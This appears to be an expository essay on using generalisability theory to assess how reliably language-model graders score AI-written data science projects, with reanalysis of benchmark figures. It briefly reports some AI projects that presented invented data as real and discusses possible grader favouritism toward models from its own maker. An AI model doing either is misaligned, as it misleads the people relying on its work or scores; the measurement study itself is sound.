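# Generalisability theory for automated rubric grading of AI-produced data science projects

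## The grading pipeline and the idea of splitting score variance

Generalisability theory is a branch of measurement statistics that studies how much of a score comes from the thing being scored and how much from the circumstances of the scoring. Educational psychologists developed it in the 1960s for examinations, essays and practical tests, and researchers have recently begun using it to evaluate artificial intelligence. An AI system (a language model together with its prompts and tools) can now produce a complete data science project. It downloads a dataset, cleans and tests it, draws the figures and writes a short paper about the findings. Marking such projects by hand is slow, so researchers often have another language model score each one against a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. Generalisability theory lets them work out how much the results would change with a different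 grader, project or rubric.

Suppose an AI system's project scores 36 out of 45. That score alone doesn't show whether another grader would have given the same mark, whether the system would earn it again on a different dataset, or whether a rubric with more points for the statistics and fewer for the captions would have led to a similar percentage. On the undergraduate assignment that Hughes and Alexander (2026) adapted for AI systems in *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects*, 36 is the line between a B+ and an A−, so a difference of one point matters. The choice of grader can shift scores by more than that. When Hughes and Alexander had two language models mark the same 40 student projects, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 25.4 points on average and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave 20.3.

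### What the grader does

In Hughes and Alexander's pipeline, a program calls the language model separately for each rubric item, or scored criterion. Each call contains the criterion, a description of what earns each number of points, and the relevant project files. For reproducibility, the model receives all the scripts and the README file; for figures, it receives the source code and images of the rendered pages. The model returns a number and a brief comment, and the program adds the item scores to get the total. One item, worth 2 points, concerns measurement, meaning how events in the world became entries in the dataset. A "thorough and specific" explanation earns 2, an explanation without much depth earns 1, and little or no explanation earns 0. Under the standing instructions, the model must also apply publication-level standards and give the lower mark when it is unsure between two.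 That second instruction plausibly introduces some severity, a consistent tendency to score lower than other graders or than people do.

Another arrangement, used by Alexander (2026) in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, first runs the project's code in a clean environment, then sends the model the whole rubric, all the files and the record of the run in a single call. The model returns a score for every rubric item, and ordinary code computes the total. The model receives the figures only as source code, not as images. The two arrangements probably would not give identical marks even with the same language model, so "grader" here means the whole combination of model, version, prompt and settings, and changing the prompt alone makes a new grader.

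### Why one error term is not enough

The traditional account of measurement error, classical test theory, fits on one line:

X = T + E

X is the observed score, T is the "true" score that the person or project deserves, and E is random error. Reliability is the share of the variance of X (its average squared distance from the mean) that comes from T. The problem is that E combines everything that could have gone differently.

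Suppose the rubric totals of a set of AI systems have a reliability of .70. The other 30 per cent of the variance might come from a grader that gives different marks when it rereads the same project, from disagreement between graders, or from AI systems that do well on one dataset and badly on the next. Each source has its own remedy (rerun the grader, add graders, commission more projects), but the reliability figure alone doesn't show which is needed. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, makes the same point about benchmarks, noting that adding questions doesn't help if the problem is disagreement among raters.

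The single error term also leads to wrong forecasts. *Generalizability Theory*, a 1992 teaching module by the measurement specialist Robert Brennan, includes a made-up writing test with three essay prompts, two raters and a reliability of .74. If the test doubles to six prompts, the classical Spearman–Brown formula predicts a reliability of 2 × .74 / (1 + .74) = .85, but the correct value is .82. The formula halves all of the error, but some of the error comes from the two raters ranking the writers differently, and extra prompts don't reduce that part. The discrepancy is small here because the raters mostly agreed, and it would be larger if they agreed less.

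### The theory and its vocabulary

Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser published the alternative in 1963, in a paper subtitled "A liberalization of reliability theory". Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, treat this paper as the first on generalisability theory, which they describe as "a theory of the multifaceted errors of a behavioral measurement". The same three researchers published a paper in 1965 on scores affected by several sources of variance at once, and in 1972, with Nanda, they published the monograph *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. According to Brennan and Liao (2020), in *Generalizability Theory References*, most researchers date the theory from that monograph, though one could argue that it originated in the 1920s. Their bibliography includes Burt's 1936 analysis of examination marks, an early study of a similar problem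 to the one here. Brennan published a book on the theory, also called *Generalizability Theory*, in 2001.

Generalisability theory takes most of its statistical methods from the analysis of variance. It adds a set of decisions that an investigator has to make openly, and most of its terms refer to those decisions.

The **object of measurement** is whatever the scores are meant to distinguish. For AI-written data science, it could be the project (is this one good enough to use?) or the AI system (which of these two does better work?). If an AI system produces one excellent project and one poor one, the difference between them is signal for the first question and noise for the second.

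A **facet** is a source of variation in the measuring conditions, such as graders, rubric items, or runs. A run is one repetition of the same grading by the same grader on the same project. The investigator decides which conditions are acceptable members of a facet. In the 1992 module, Brennan imagines one investigator who would accept as raters only college instructors with a doctorate in English, and another who is interested in high school teachers. Both choices are valid, but the results apply to different groups of raters. With language models, the investigator must likewise decide whether a small, cheap model, or last year's version of a large one, counts as an acceptable grader.

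The **universe score** is the average score an object would get over all the acceptable conditions. It corresponds to the true score in classical test theory, except that it is always relative to a stated universe. A project's universe score over all frontier models with a given prompt may differ considerably from its universe score over all competent human markers.

A grading design is **crossed** if every grader scores every project. If each project has its own separate set of graders, graders are **nested** within projects. Language models make crossing easy because they can handle the workload. Alexander, for example, had seven graders mark all 147 first-round submissions.

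A facet is **random** if its conditions stand in for a larger set, as when three graders represent all the graders a team might reasonably have used. It is **fixed** if its conditions are the same every time, and the conclusions then apply only to those conditions. In Brennan's writing test, treating the three prompts as fixed raises the coefficient from .74 to .88 for the same scores, but it narrows the claim from how well these people write to how well they write on these three prompts. A team that intends to keep using one grader could call its grader fixed by the same reasoning, though Stanford AIMS Lab lists drift in model versions among the ordinary sources of inconsistency, so the grader may not stay the same.

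The work then has two stages. A **G study** (G for generalisability) collects scores under varied conditions and estimates how much variance each source contributes. A **D study** (D for decision) uses those estimates to calculate how precise another design would be, such as one with more or fewer graders. The D study needs no new data, but its results can only be as good as the G study's estimates. To estimate the variance among graders, a G study needs at least two of them. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a set of teaching slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), calls this "the problem of one". With a single grader, that variance is mixed into other terms and biases the resulting coefficients.

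### Projects crossed with graders

The simplest useful case has every grader score every project once, with the rubric total as the score. Write p for a project and g for a grader. Then

X(p,g) = μ + ν(p) + ν(g) + ν(pg)

Here μ is the mean over all projects and all graders. The term ν(p) is the project's average minus μ, and ν(g) is the grader's average minus μ, which is negative for a severe grader. The rest of the score is ν(pg).

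A cell from the NCME slides shows the arithmetic, with the test-taker treated as a project and the test question as a grader. The overall mean is 4.6, the project's average is 5.8 and the grader's average is 4.4. The project is therefore 1.2 above the mean and the grader 0.2 below it, which gives an expected score of 5.6. The actual score is 4, so ν(pg) is −1.6. Part of that shortfall may be consistent, meaning that this grader would always score this project lower than their averages predict, and part may be chance that a second run would not repeat. One run per cell is not enough to separate the two. A full model of the pipeline would add runs and rubric items as further facets.

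Because the effects are uncorrelated, their variances add:

σ²(X) = σ²(p) + σ²(g) + σ²(pg)

Each term on the right is a **variance component**. The first is the spread of the projects' universe scores, which the grading is meant to detect. The second is the spread in severity among graders. The third, the interaction, is large when graders rank the projects differently or when their scores are noisy.

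How much of this counts as error depends on the use of the scores. If the aim is a ranking, a grader that takes four points off every project does no harm, since the order stays the same. **Relative error** accordingly leaves severity out. If the aim is to decide whether a project has reached 36 points, those four points may decide the matter, and **absolute error**, the plain difference between a project's observed score and its universe score, includes them. For an average over n(g) graders the two error variances are

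σ²(δ) = σ²(pg) / n(g)  (relative)

σ²(Δ) = σ²(g) / n(g) + σ²(pg) / n(g)  (absolute)

and each has a coefficient to go with it:

Eρ² = σ²(p) / (σ²(p) + σ²(δ))  (generalisability coefficient)

Φ = σ²(p) / (σ²(p) + σ²(Δ))  (dependability coefficient)

Both coefficients range from 0 to 1, and Φ is never larger than Eρ². In this one-facet design, Eρ² equals Cronbach's alpha, which Cronbach published in 1951 and researchers still report routinely. Eρ² is the appropriate coefficient for ranking AI systems on a leaderboard, while Φ is appropriate for applying a pass mark. The five-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 would barely affect Eρ² but could lower Φ substantially.

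That holds only for crossed designs. Suppose a team splits the marking to save money, with one grader for the first half of the projects and another for the rest. If one grader is more severe, severity distorts the ranking as well, because only some projects get that grader. In the fully nested case, where every project has its own graders, relative and absolute error both equal (σ²(g) + σ²(pg)) / n(g). Crossing requires more calls to the model but keeps severity from affecting the ranking.

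### Brennan's worked example

The standard illustration, which has more than one facet, comes from school science. In 1989–90 the California Assessment Program ran a voluntary statewide test in which students rotated through five stations, spending about fifteen minutes at each. They worked out which materials conduct electricity, devised a classification of leaves, identified an unknown rock, measured properties of water, and tested lake water to find out why fish were dying. Three raters scored all the written answers from 0 to 4, using a rubric that teams of teachers had developed. Shavelson, Baxter and Gao reported the data in 1993, and Brennan (2000) uses them to work through the whole procedure in *Performance Assessments from the Perspective of Generalizability Theory*.

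Persons, tasks and raters are fully crossed, so the score variance has seven components. To move from the G study to a D study, we divide each component by the number of tasks if it involves tasks, by the number of raters if it involves raters, and by the product of the two numbers if it involves both. The component for persons is not divided.

| Source | One task, one rater | Five tasks, three raters | Ten tasks, one rater |
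|---|---|---|---|
| Person | .298 | .298 | .298 |
| Task | .092 | .018 | .009 |
| Rater | .003 | .001 | .003 |
| Person × task | .493 | .099 | .049 |
| Person × rater | .000 | .000 | .000 |
| Task × rater | .002 | .000 | .000 |
| Residual | .148 | .010 | .015 |
| Relative error variance | .64 | .11 | .06 |
| Absolute error variance | .74 | .13 | .08 |
| Generalisability coefficient | .32 | .73 | .82 |
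| Dependability coefficient | .29 | .70 | .80 |

The seven components in the first column sum to 1.036. Nearly half of that, .493, comes from the interaction between persons and tasks, which means a student who did well with the rocks might do badly with the lake water. The tasks also differ somewhat in average difficulty (.092). Apart from the residual, the three components that involve raters add up to only .005, about half a per cent of the total. The raters were almost equally severe, and they ranked the students in practically the same order.

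With two facets the generalisability coefficient becomes

Eρ² = σ²(p) / (σ²(p) + σ²(pt)/n(t) + σ²(pr)/n(r) + σ²(ptr)/(n(t) × n(r)))

where t stands for tasks, r for raters and ptr for the residual. For five tasks and three raters this is

.298 / (.298 + .493/5 + .000/3 + .148/15) = .298 / .406 = .73

and for ten tasks and one rater

.298 / (.298 + .493/10 + .000/1 + .148/10) = .298 / .362 = .82

The better design also requires less marking, with ten readings per student instead of fifteen. It is better because the large component, .493, shrinks only when the number of tasks grows. Of the components that extra raters could shrink, one was already zero and the other, the residual, had already been reduced by using five tasks. With five tasks, the formula caps the coefficient at .75 even with infinitely many raters, and dropping from three raters to one lowers the coefficient by just .03. However,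 somebody has to devise ten tasks, and the students have to spend two and a half hours on them instead of an hour and a quarter, which Brennan concedes would not be trivial.

Investigators can also choose a design by the likely error in an individual score, which is the square root of the absolute error variance. They might care more about this than about a coefficient, which is a ratio and so falls when the objects resemble one another, however careful the measurement. With five tasks and three raters, the likely error is .36 points on the four-point scale. For a 95 per cent interval one point wide, the Californian test would need about twelve tasks with one rater, or ten with three. Brennan advises reporting the error variances alongside the coefficients and, in any case, the variance components themselves.

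### Do language models behave like trained raters?

The Californian pattern is typical. In almost all the performance assessments in the literature that Brennan reviewed, the person-by-task component is large, and in many of them the rater components are small. He attributes the small rater components to well-defined rubrics and well-trained raters. Raters did not always agree this well. In 1912 and 1913, Starch and Elliott found that teachers without agreed rubrics or training gave a wide range of grades to the same high school work in English and geometry. Raters improved because people learned how to improve them, but no comparable method exists for reducing the person-by-task component. Making the tasks more alike would probably shrink it, but the test would then cover less of the subject.

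Rater agreement alone is not enough to check a grading pipeline. Scores from two raters who mark the same answers to the same task will correlate highly whenever the rubric and training are good, because both sets of marks reflect each student's luck with that task. Brennan's approximate formula for this correlation counts the person-by-task component as signal instead of error. With the Californian numbers, this gives (.298 + .493) / (.298 + .493 + .000 + .148) = .84. The coefficient for generalising beyond that one task is .32. Both figures describe one reading of one answer, so a report that gave only the .84 would mislead most of its readers.

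In AI evaluation, AI systems take the place of students, datasets or assignments take the place of tasks, and language models take the place of raters. The lesson would then be to commission more projects and not worry much about adding graders. This may well hold, but it depends on the rater variance components being small, and whether they are small for language models is an open question.

A language model's closest equivalent to rater training is its prompt, and the early evidence on severity is not encouraging. In California the standard deviation of rater severity was about .05 points (the square root of .003), a little over 1 per cent of the scale. Hughes and Alexander's two graders differed by 11 per cent of their scale. Two graders are far too few to estimate a variance, and these two were not calibrated against each other, so the comparison shows little more than that graders sharing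 a rubric can still differ in severity.

The projects also differ from the Californian stations, which were identical for every student, because an AI system given a free hand picks its own question and data. Brennan reports that raters tend to agree less when people produce unique products, especially portfolios. In 2000 he also doubted the presumption that computerised scoring would reduce rater error. He thought it could, but somebody has to write the scoring rules, and different experts might write different ones. The rules are now prompts and model weights rather than explicit algorithms, but his argument seems to carry over fairly easily.

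Stanford AIMS Lab treats a language model that judges answers as one more rater, with its own leniency, biases for or against particular models, and variation from run to run. In the chapter's simulated evaluation, rater disagreement is the largest source of variability that a designer could fix, the reverse of the Californian result. Because the simulation's results depend on the assumptions built into it, this shows only that the reverse is possible.

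Real data seem to point the other way. When seven language models graded the same first-round projects, Alexander attributed 4 per cent of the variation in scores to the grader and 84 per cent to the submission, a split similar to California's. But the submissions ranged from excellent work to projects that scored zero for presenting invented data as real, and a spread that wide makes any grader's share look small. The 84 per cent also combines lasting differences between AI systems with each system's variation from project to project, which Brennan's example keeps separate. Only the project-to-project variation corresponds to the .493.

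## A benchmark of AI-written data science projects and what its published figures show

Hughes and Alexander published their benchmark in February 2026. They ran one grading program on 40 projects by students and 40 by language models, and published enough of the results to support part of a G study. A reader can calculate the run-to-run variance and the severity gap between two graders from the tables. Estimating the dependability of a single score requires an extra assumption about how much the student projects differ. Other components can't be estimated because Hughes and Alexander didn't publish the scores behind them.

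### The student projects and the rubric

After the class ended and grades were final, Hughes and Alexander asked students individually for permission to use their repositories, and obtained 40. Each repository contains data tests, a paper written in Quarto (a format that combines prose with the code for the figures), a bibliography and a README that explains how to reproduce the work. The researchers converted the R projects to Python, changing as little as they could, and anonymised all 40 repositories.

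Two people independently marked every project against this rubric:

| Group | Rubric items, with maximum points | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Reproducible workflow 5, tests 3, author, date and repository 1 | 9 |
| Presentation | Title 2, abstract 4, introduction 4 | 10 |
| Analysis | Measurement 2, data 4, discussion 4 | 10 |
| Graphs | Data tables 2, results figures 4, captions 2 | 8 |
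| Referencing | Cross-references 1, references 2, Python cited 1 | 4 |
| Writing | Professionalism 3, banned words 1 | 4 |

Six of the 17 items account for 25 of the 45 points. Four items are yes-or-no questions worth one point each, and a paper loses the point on one of them if it uses any word from a banned list that includes "delve", "crucial" and "comprehensive". No item is devoted to whether the results are correct, so a tidy paper with a wrong finding could still score well.

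Hughes and Alexander used part of the student set to tune their grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it mark these projects, compared its marks with the human ones, and changed the prompts and settings where the two differed. They also made some larger changes, such as giving the model each part of a project separately. Then they ran the grader ten times on each of the 40 projects. They report that its totals came within 10 per cent of the human totals and that its marks did not differ substantially from human marks in any category.

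### Seven AI systems, five projects each

An AI system in this benchmark writes its project in nine steps: planning, download, cleaning, tests, package requirements, references, figures, paper and README. Each step is a separate call to the model, which is given the earlier steps and the relevant part of the rubric. Students had more freedom in choosing data, but the AI systems had to pick one of three City of Toronto datasets (on city vehicles, deaths of people experiencing homelessness, and neighbourhood profiles) because models often got stuck when left to choose. If a script failed, the program sent the error message back to the model and prompted it again. Llama 4 needed 24 retries and Gemini 3 Pro needed 22. Hughes and Alexander acknowledge that a stricter test would give less help.

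The grader marked every project three times. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with an average of 38 points out of 45, and GPT-4o came last with 15. The other five systems (GPT-5.2, Grok-4, Llama 4 and two versions of Gemini 3) averaged 37, 35, 31, 27 and 23. Sonnet 4.5 also wrote five of the 40 AI projects, but Hughes and Alexander left it out of the ranking because it was the grader.

Newer models have superseded these systems. Anthropic's list of current and retired models, *Model deprecations*, includes four later versions of Opus, and OpenAI will shut off programmers' access to GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. The scores are therefore a record of early 2026, but they are still useful for studying the grading, because such a study depends more on the spread of the scores than on which systems received them.

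Grading the AI projects cost more than generating them. The seven systems' 35 projects cost about $13 to generate, from $0.32 for Llama 4's five projects to $4.75 for Opus 4.6's five. Grading all 40 AI projects three times with Sonnet 4.5 cost $58.87 and took 3.9 hours. Each complete grading of a project cost about 49 cents, or about 3 cents per rubric item.

### How much a second reading changes the total

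Hughes and Alexander report the standard deviation of each AI project's three totals. It is zero for nine of the 40 projects, so Sonnet 4.5 gave each of those the same total every time. The largest value, 2.1, occurs twice and would result from totals of 30, 31 and 34, for example.

Squaring each of the 40 standard deviations and averaging the squares gives a variance component of about 1.0 point squared. Squaring the average standard deviation of 0.8 instead gives only 0.64, because averaging first gives less weight to the few projects on which the grader's scores varied most.

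In the ten-run check on the student projects, the average standard deviation was somewhat higher, at 1.2 points, which implies a run variance of at least 1.4. By either estimate, a single reading typically differs from the average of many readings by a little over a point, and averaging three readings reduces the error to well under a point. The grader's totals are therefore steady on a 45-point scale. Changes in individual rubric items could still cancel out within a total, and the tables do not include the item scores needed to check.

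### Two graders on the same student projects

Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 each marked the student projects three times. Because there are repeated runs, the earlier model gains a term:

X(p,g,r) = μ + ν(p) + ν(g) + ν(pg) + ν(r)

Here ν(r) is the difference between one run's total and the average that this grader would give this project over many runs. The error variances become

σ²(δ) = σ²(pg) / n(g) + σ²(r) / (n(g) × n(r))  (relative)

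σ²(Δ) = σ²(g) / n(g) + σ²(δ)  (absolute)

The grader component, σ²(g), which enters only absolute error, comes from the two graders' averages of 25.4 and 20.3. The variance of two numbers is half their squared difference, so

(25.4 − 20.3)² / 2 = 13.0

A stricter calculation would subtract a little for the noise in averages over 40 projects, but at most about a quarter of a point squared.

The other components come from the correlation of .85 between the two graders. Suppose that it describes the three-run averages, and that both graders spread their scores equally widely. Then it is the share of the variance in those averages that the graders have in common:

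σ²(p) / (σ²(p) + σ²(pg) + σ²(r)/3) = .85

This gives the ratio of signal to relative error. Calculating the size of each also requires the spread of the student projects' scores, which Hughes and Alexander don't report, so the table below assumes standard deviations of 4, 6 and 8 points. With a standard deviation of 6, the variance of the averages is 36. The project component is .85 × 36 = 30.6, and the remaining 5.4 consists of .3 from the runs and 5.1 from the interaction between projects and graders. The coefficients are for one grader and one run.

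| Assumed standard deviation | Project | Grader | Project × grader | Run | Generalisability | Dependability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 13.6 | 13.0 | 2.1 | 1.0 | .82 | .46 |
| 6 points | 30.6 | 13.0 | 5.1 | 1.0 | .83 | .62 |
| 8 points | 54.4 | 13.0 | 9.3 | 1.0 | .84 | .70 |

The generalisability coefficient hardly changes with the assumed spread among the students, because it depends mostly on the correlation. A single reading by either model ranks the student projects reasonably well in every case. Dependability is much lower and varies a lot with the assumed spread, because the severity variance stays at 13 points squared while the variance in project quality changes. If the students were all fairly similar, less than half of the variance in a single score would reflect the quality of the project.

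In the middle row, having the same grader read each project three times instead of once raises dependability by less than .01. Adding a second grader raises it to .76. Hughes and Alexander's three runs were therefore useful for checking consistency, but they barely reduce the largest source of error in an absolute score.

The effect on letter grades could be large. An A− requires 36 points, and Opus 4.6 scored 38 and the runner-up 37. If GPT-5.2 were harsher on AI projects by the same margin as on student projects, it would give them about 33 and 32, and no system would get an A−, though the ranking of the seven systems could stay the same.

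These estimates would be rough even if the assumed spread were correct. With 40 projects, the 95 per cent interval around a correlation of .85 runs from about .73 to .92. Hughes and Alexander also call the .85 a rank-order agreement. If they calculated it from ranks, it only approximates the ordinary correlation that the formula requires, although the two are usually close when no scores are extreme.

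The grader component is much less certain because two graders give only one degree of freedom. Under the usual assumptions, the 95 per cent interval for their variance runs from 2.6 to over 13,000, and the upper end makes no sense on a 45-point scale. The 13.0 therefore describes how far apart these two models were and is not a reliable estimate for language models in general.

The gap may also be unusually wide because Hughes and Alexander adjusted the prompts until Sonnet 4.5 agreed with people, and used GPT-5.2 only to validate the result. A prompt that corrects one model's leniency could easily make another model too strict, and their data can't separate the effects of the prompt from those of the model. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate how appropriate second-language learners' responses are, avoids this problem by treating prompts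 and models as separate facets and having every model use every prompt.

### The spread between AI systems

For a leaderboard, the object of measurement is the AI system, and the signal is the variance between systems. The seven averages have a variance of about 70 points squared, which falls to about 35 without GPT-4o.

That is a large change from removing one system, GPT-4o, and there is a decent case for removing it. It dates from 2024, and hardly anyone choosing a system for data analysis today would consider it, so keeping it would only inflate the reliability coefficient. In Alexander's follow-up study of seven newer systems, two weak ones have an even larger effect. The variance between systems, based on the marks that other models gave the systems' first submissions, is about 1,250 percentage points squared with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5.3 Flash and about 210 without them.

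The 70 also includes some chance variation, because each average depends on which five projects the system happened to write. The grader's run-to-run noise is negligible here (1.0 divided by 15 readings), but project-to-project variation may not be, and it differs greatly between systems. Opus 4.6's five projects all scored between 84 and 87 per cent, while GPT-4o's ranged from 13 to 48 per cent.

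The range of five values from a normal distribution averages 2.3 standard deviations, so dividing each system's range by 2.3 gives a rough estimate of its standard deviation. For GPT-4o's projects the estimate is about 7 points, which means its average of 15 could easily be off by 3. For Opus 4.6 it is about 0.6 points, roughly what the grader's inconsistency on those same projects would produce by itself, so the scores don't show a difference in quality among the five projects. A single pooled variance component for projects would be too small for GPT-4o and too large for Opus 4.6.

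The scores also mix each system's skill with its choice of dataset. Each system picked from the three Toronto datasets, so if one of them lends itself to a better paper, the systems that chose it had an advantage that looks like skill. Separating the two effects would require every system to work on every dataset.

### Gaps in the validation

The most useful missing component is the disagreement between human markers. Two people marked each student project independently, which would allow an estimate of human rater variance, but they then resolved their differences through discussion, and the benchmark keeps the agreed mark. The agreed marks probably gave Hughes and Alexander a better target for tuning the grader, and the disagreements helped them improve the rubric by showing where the instructions needed more detail. But interpreting a gap of 5.1 points between two language models requires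 knowing how much two people typically differ. The gap would be alarming if that difference were one point, but not if it were six. The marks from before the discussions would provide this comparison.

The claim that the grader comes within 10 per cent of people is weakened by how it was tested. Hughes and Alexander divided the student projects into training and test sets, but they ran the final check on all 40, including those they had used to adjust the prompts. Agreement on those projects is partly a result of that tuning. Using only the test projects would give a fairer estimate of how the grader handles new work, though a noisier one because there are so few of them.

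The student projects may also be a poor match for the best AI projects. Sonnet 4.5 gave the student projects an average of 25.4 points. If their standard deviation was 6 points, Opus 4.6's average of 38 is about two standard deviations higher, and we would expect only about one student project in 40 to score that well. Hughes and Alexander would then have checked the grader against people mostly on projects in the middle of the scale, but used it to rank systems near the top.

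Student work also cannot show whether a grader favours models from the company that made it. The grader could agree perfectly with people on all 40 student projects and still score one company's models too highly. This matters because the grader and the winning system both come from Anthropic. Leaving out Sonnet 4.5's projects prevents the grader from scoring its own work, but does not rule out bias towards Opus 4.6.

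Hughes and Alexander seem to have collected a second set of scores, since their cost figures include $36.05 for having GPT-5.2 grade all the AI projects three times, which took 2.7 hours. They don't publish these scores. Readers could use them to check whether Opus 4.6 kept its lead under a grader from another company, and to estimate the interaction between AI systems and graders. That interaction is the part of the grader's error that matters most for a leaderboard, because it doesn't shrink as a system writes more projects. It can't be estimated from the student data, because a grader's preference for one student's style affects only one project, while a preference for one system's style affects all of that system's projects in the same direction. Even two sets of scores would leave some doubt about favouritism, since GPT-5.2 is one of the seven systems and a proper test for same-maker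 preference needs more graders from each company.

Agreement between the two models is also weak evidence that either is right. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* warns that graders trained on overlapping data may agree because they share the same flaws. If Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both score projects too highly for a confident discussion section, that shared error raises their correlation, and the calculation above counts it as project variance. Generalisability theory cannot detect the error from the models' scores alone. The human marks help here, but only for faults that also occur in student projects.

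### The follow-up with seven graders

Alexander's November study fills some of the gaps. Its split of 84 per cent for the submission and 4 per cent for the grader leaves 12 per cent for the interaction and the noise between runs, and no assumption about the spread is necessary. If these percentages are shares of the variance components, the coefficients for one grader and one run are

84 / (84 + 12) = .88  (generalisability)

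84 / (84 + 4 + 12) = .84  (dependability)

If they are instead shares of the sums of squares, another common way to report such a breakdown, the coefficients are about .85 and .82. The difference is too small to matter.

The generalisability coefficient is close to the one for the student projects, but dependability is far higher than their .46 to .70 because the submissions' wide spread in quality outweighs the graders' differences in severity. On the same submissions, the newer graders' average marks ranged from 55 to 78 per cent, a gap of 23 percentage points, compared with 11 between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. A team grading projects that are all of similar quality would probably get dependability closer to the student figures.

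The two studies aren't directly comparable, since the follow-up uses single-call grading and a different rubric, with 26 items worth 108 points. The follow-up also doesn't show which rubric items the graders disagreed about, because Alexander gives each AI system's average score on each item without breaking it down by grader. For instance, Opus 5.5 lost most of its first-round points on the same few items, but the averages don't show whether the graders disagreed about those items or about the whole rubric.

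Collecting the missing scores from the original benchmark has become harder because Anthropic retired the grader, Sonnet 4.5, on 30 November 2026, and requests to it on the company's own platforms now fail. Some partner platforms set their own retirement dates, so it may still be available there for a while. The recommended replacement, Sonnet 5.5, may be a better grader, but a team would have to compare its scores with the human marks again. Anthropic's interface also no longer accepts the temperature setting, which controls the randomness of a model's output, so a team can't use that setting to make the new grader more consistent from run to run.

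The model's retirement date is fourteen months after the date in its name, 29 September 2025, so a team could have treated this grader as fixed for at most that long. Anyone comparing scores over a longer period needs to know how much a change of grader affects them.

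## Designing the scoring experiment

Most of the gaps in Hughes and Alexander's figures come from the study's design, and better statistics would not fill them. For instance, marks from one grader can't show how a second grader would have ranked the same AI systems. To avoid such gaps, a team planning its own study has to make several choices before it collects any scores.

### Projects or AI systems

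A teacher would treat the project as the object of measurement, while someone running a benchmark would treat the AI system as the object. They can use the same scores, but they count different parts of the variance as error.

For the benchmark, variation among one system's projects is error, which shrinks as the system produces more projects. Graders' disagreements about individual projects average out in the same way. The system-by-grader interaction, a grader's consistent tendency to overrate or underrate one system, does not average out over more projects, so it limits how reliable any single grader can be. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measures this limit on well-known chatbot benchmarks.

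Anand contrasts this choice of object with two earlier applications of generalisability theory to language-model graders, and says both took the scored response as the object. That is a fair description of Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), which treats one prompt together with one response as the unit and aims for an accurate average over many such units. Messing acknowledges that the statistical model leaves out interactions between the system that wrote a response and the grader that scored it.

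In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) had 30 students of Mandarin each write answers to the same four exam questions, and they name the student as the object of measurement. If we replace the students with AI systems and the answers with projects, this design is close to what a benchmark needs.

The team must also decide what counts as one AI system. Anand's 42 systems were 14 models, each with three prompt configurations. Differences between configurations of the same model accounted for 56 per cent of the variance between systems on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, and 26 per cent on Arena-Hard, a harder set. A team that tests each model with only one set of prompts and tools can therefore draw conclusions about that combination, but not about the model in general.

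The systems in the study should also be about as close in quality as the ones the team will later need to compare. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, the share of MT-Bench score variance due to differences between systems fell from 4.5 to 2.8 per cent.

### Which graders are acceptable

A team's universe of graders is all the graders it would accept in place of the ones it used. Since a grader is a combination of model, version, prompt and settings, the team has to say which alternatives it would accept for each part.

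*How many prompts, models, and runs?* recommends writing six to ten prompts that differ only in irrelevant ways, such as the order of the score descriptions, and having two experts confirm that they are equivalent. A prompt that adds a criterion measures something else and doesn't belong in the universe. But nearly identical prompts make the choice of prompt look less important than it is. Messing had Claude write the alternative prompts, and therefore treats the resulting estimate of prompt variance as a lower bound.

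Temperature is better treated as a fixed choice. Messing argues that different temperatures produce qualitatively different behaviour, so a team can't treat settings of 0 and 1 as interchangeable samples from a larger set. A low temperature makes repeated runs agree more closely, but it doesn't reduce disagreement between prompts or between models.

The provider, the service that runs the model, seems to matter least. Anand included the same model through two routes, and the disagreement due to the route was between 1.4 and 5.0 per cent of the disagreement between different current models. Alexander had five models re-mark twelve projects both through an intermediary, OpenRouter, and through the developer's own interface. The marks moved about as much on one route as on the other (2.2 and 1.9 percentage points for Opus 5.5, for example). Naming the provider in advance is still worthwhile,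 because an intermediary may switch a request to another host. Alexander prevented this by restricting requests to the developer's own host and turning off the fallback option.

### Can a few commercial models stand for all graders?

Song and colleagues treat their seven AI graders as a random sample from a larger universe, although they chose them deliberately to cover a range of models. Four came from OpenAI, two from Google and one from Anthropic. Human raters in most studies are not randomly selected either. In practice, the team should treat the grader facet as random if it would have been content with a different set of graders, because disagreement between graders is then error.

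The harder problem is that a few models provide little information about the rest. In the simulated example in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, the severity variance estimated from three models was .077, with a 95 per cent interval from .020 to 4.136. The universe of acceptable models may also be small. If a team would accept only twelve models and uses six of them, the usual finite-population correction halves the graders' contribution to the error.

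Which graders the universe includes can matter as much as the sample size. Anand's full panel had nine graders, including a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and the duplicate with a different route. An evaluation on 30 MT-Bench questions would need 25 graders to reach a generalisability coefficient of .8 if the universe included all nine, but five if it included only the six current models. A team that chooses its universe after seeing such results can largely determine the answer it gets.

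The alternative is to treat the graders as fixed. Huebner, Skar and Huang, in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, explain the consequences using the rating scales from a Norwegian writing assessment. Applied to graders, with AI systems as the object, their formula for the universe-score variance becomes

σ²(τ) = σ²(s) + σ²(sg) / n(g)

Here τ is the universe score, s is the system and g is the grader. The interaction between system and grader now counts as part of the universe score instead of as error, and grader severity no longer counts as error either. In the simulated example, treating the three grader models as fixed raises the generalisability coefficient from .93 to .98, although the scores are unchanged.

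With one fixed grader, the whole interaction between system and grader counts as signal, including any preference for systems from the grader's own maker. A leaderboard could then be highly reliable and still favour one company. Treating the grader as fixed is reasonable if the claim is only about how this grader scores these systems. Messing gives the example of a safety team that will deploy one particular model as its grader and needs to know how that model behaves. However, in Messing's data on political ideology, using one grader instead of averaging three raised the variance of the average score by 23 per cent for ratings on a five-point scale, and by 101 per cent when graders chose between two responses.

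Graders from the same maker may share flaws, so they are not independent draws. Anand had five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) score the same material. After adjustment for how widely each model's scores varied, models from different families disagreed 2.17 times as much as models from the same family.

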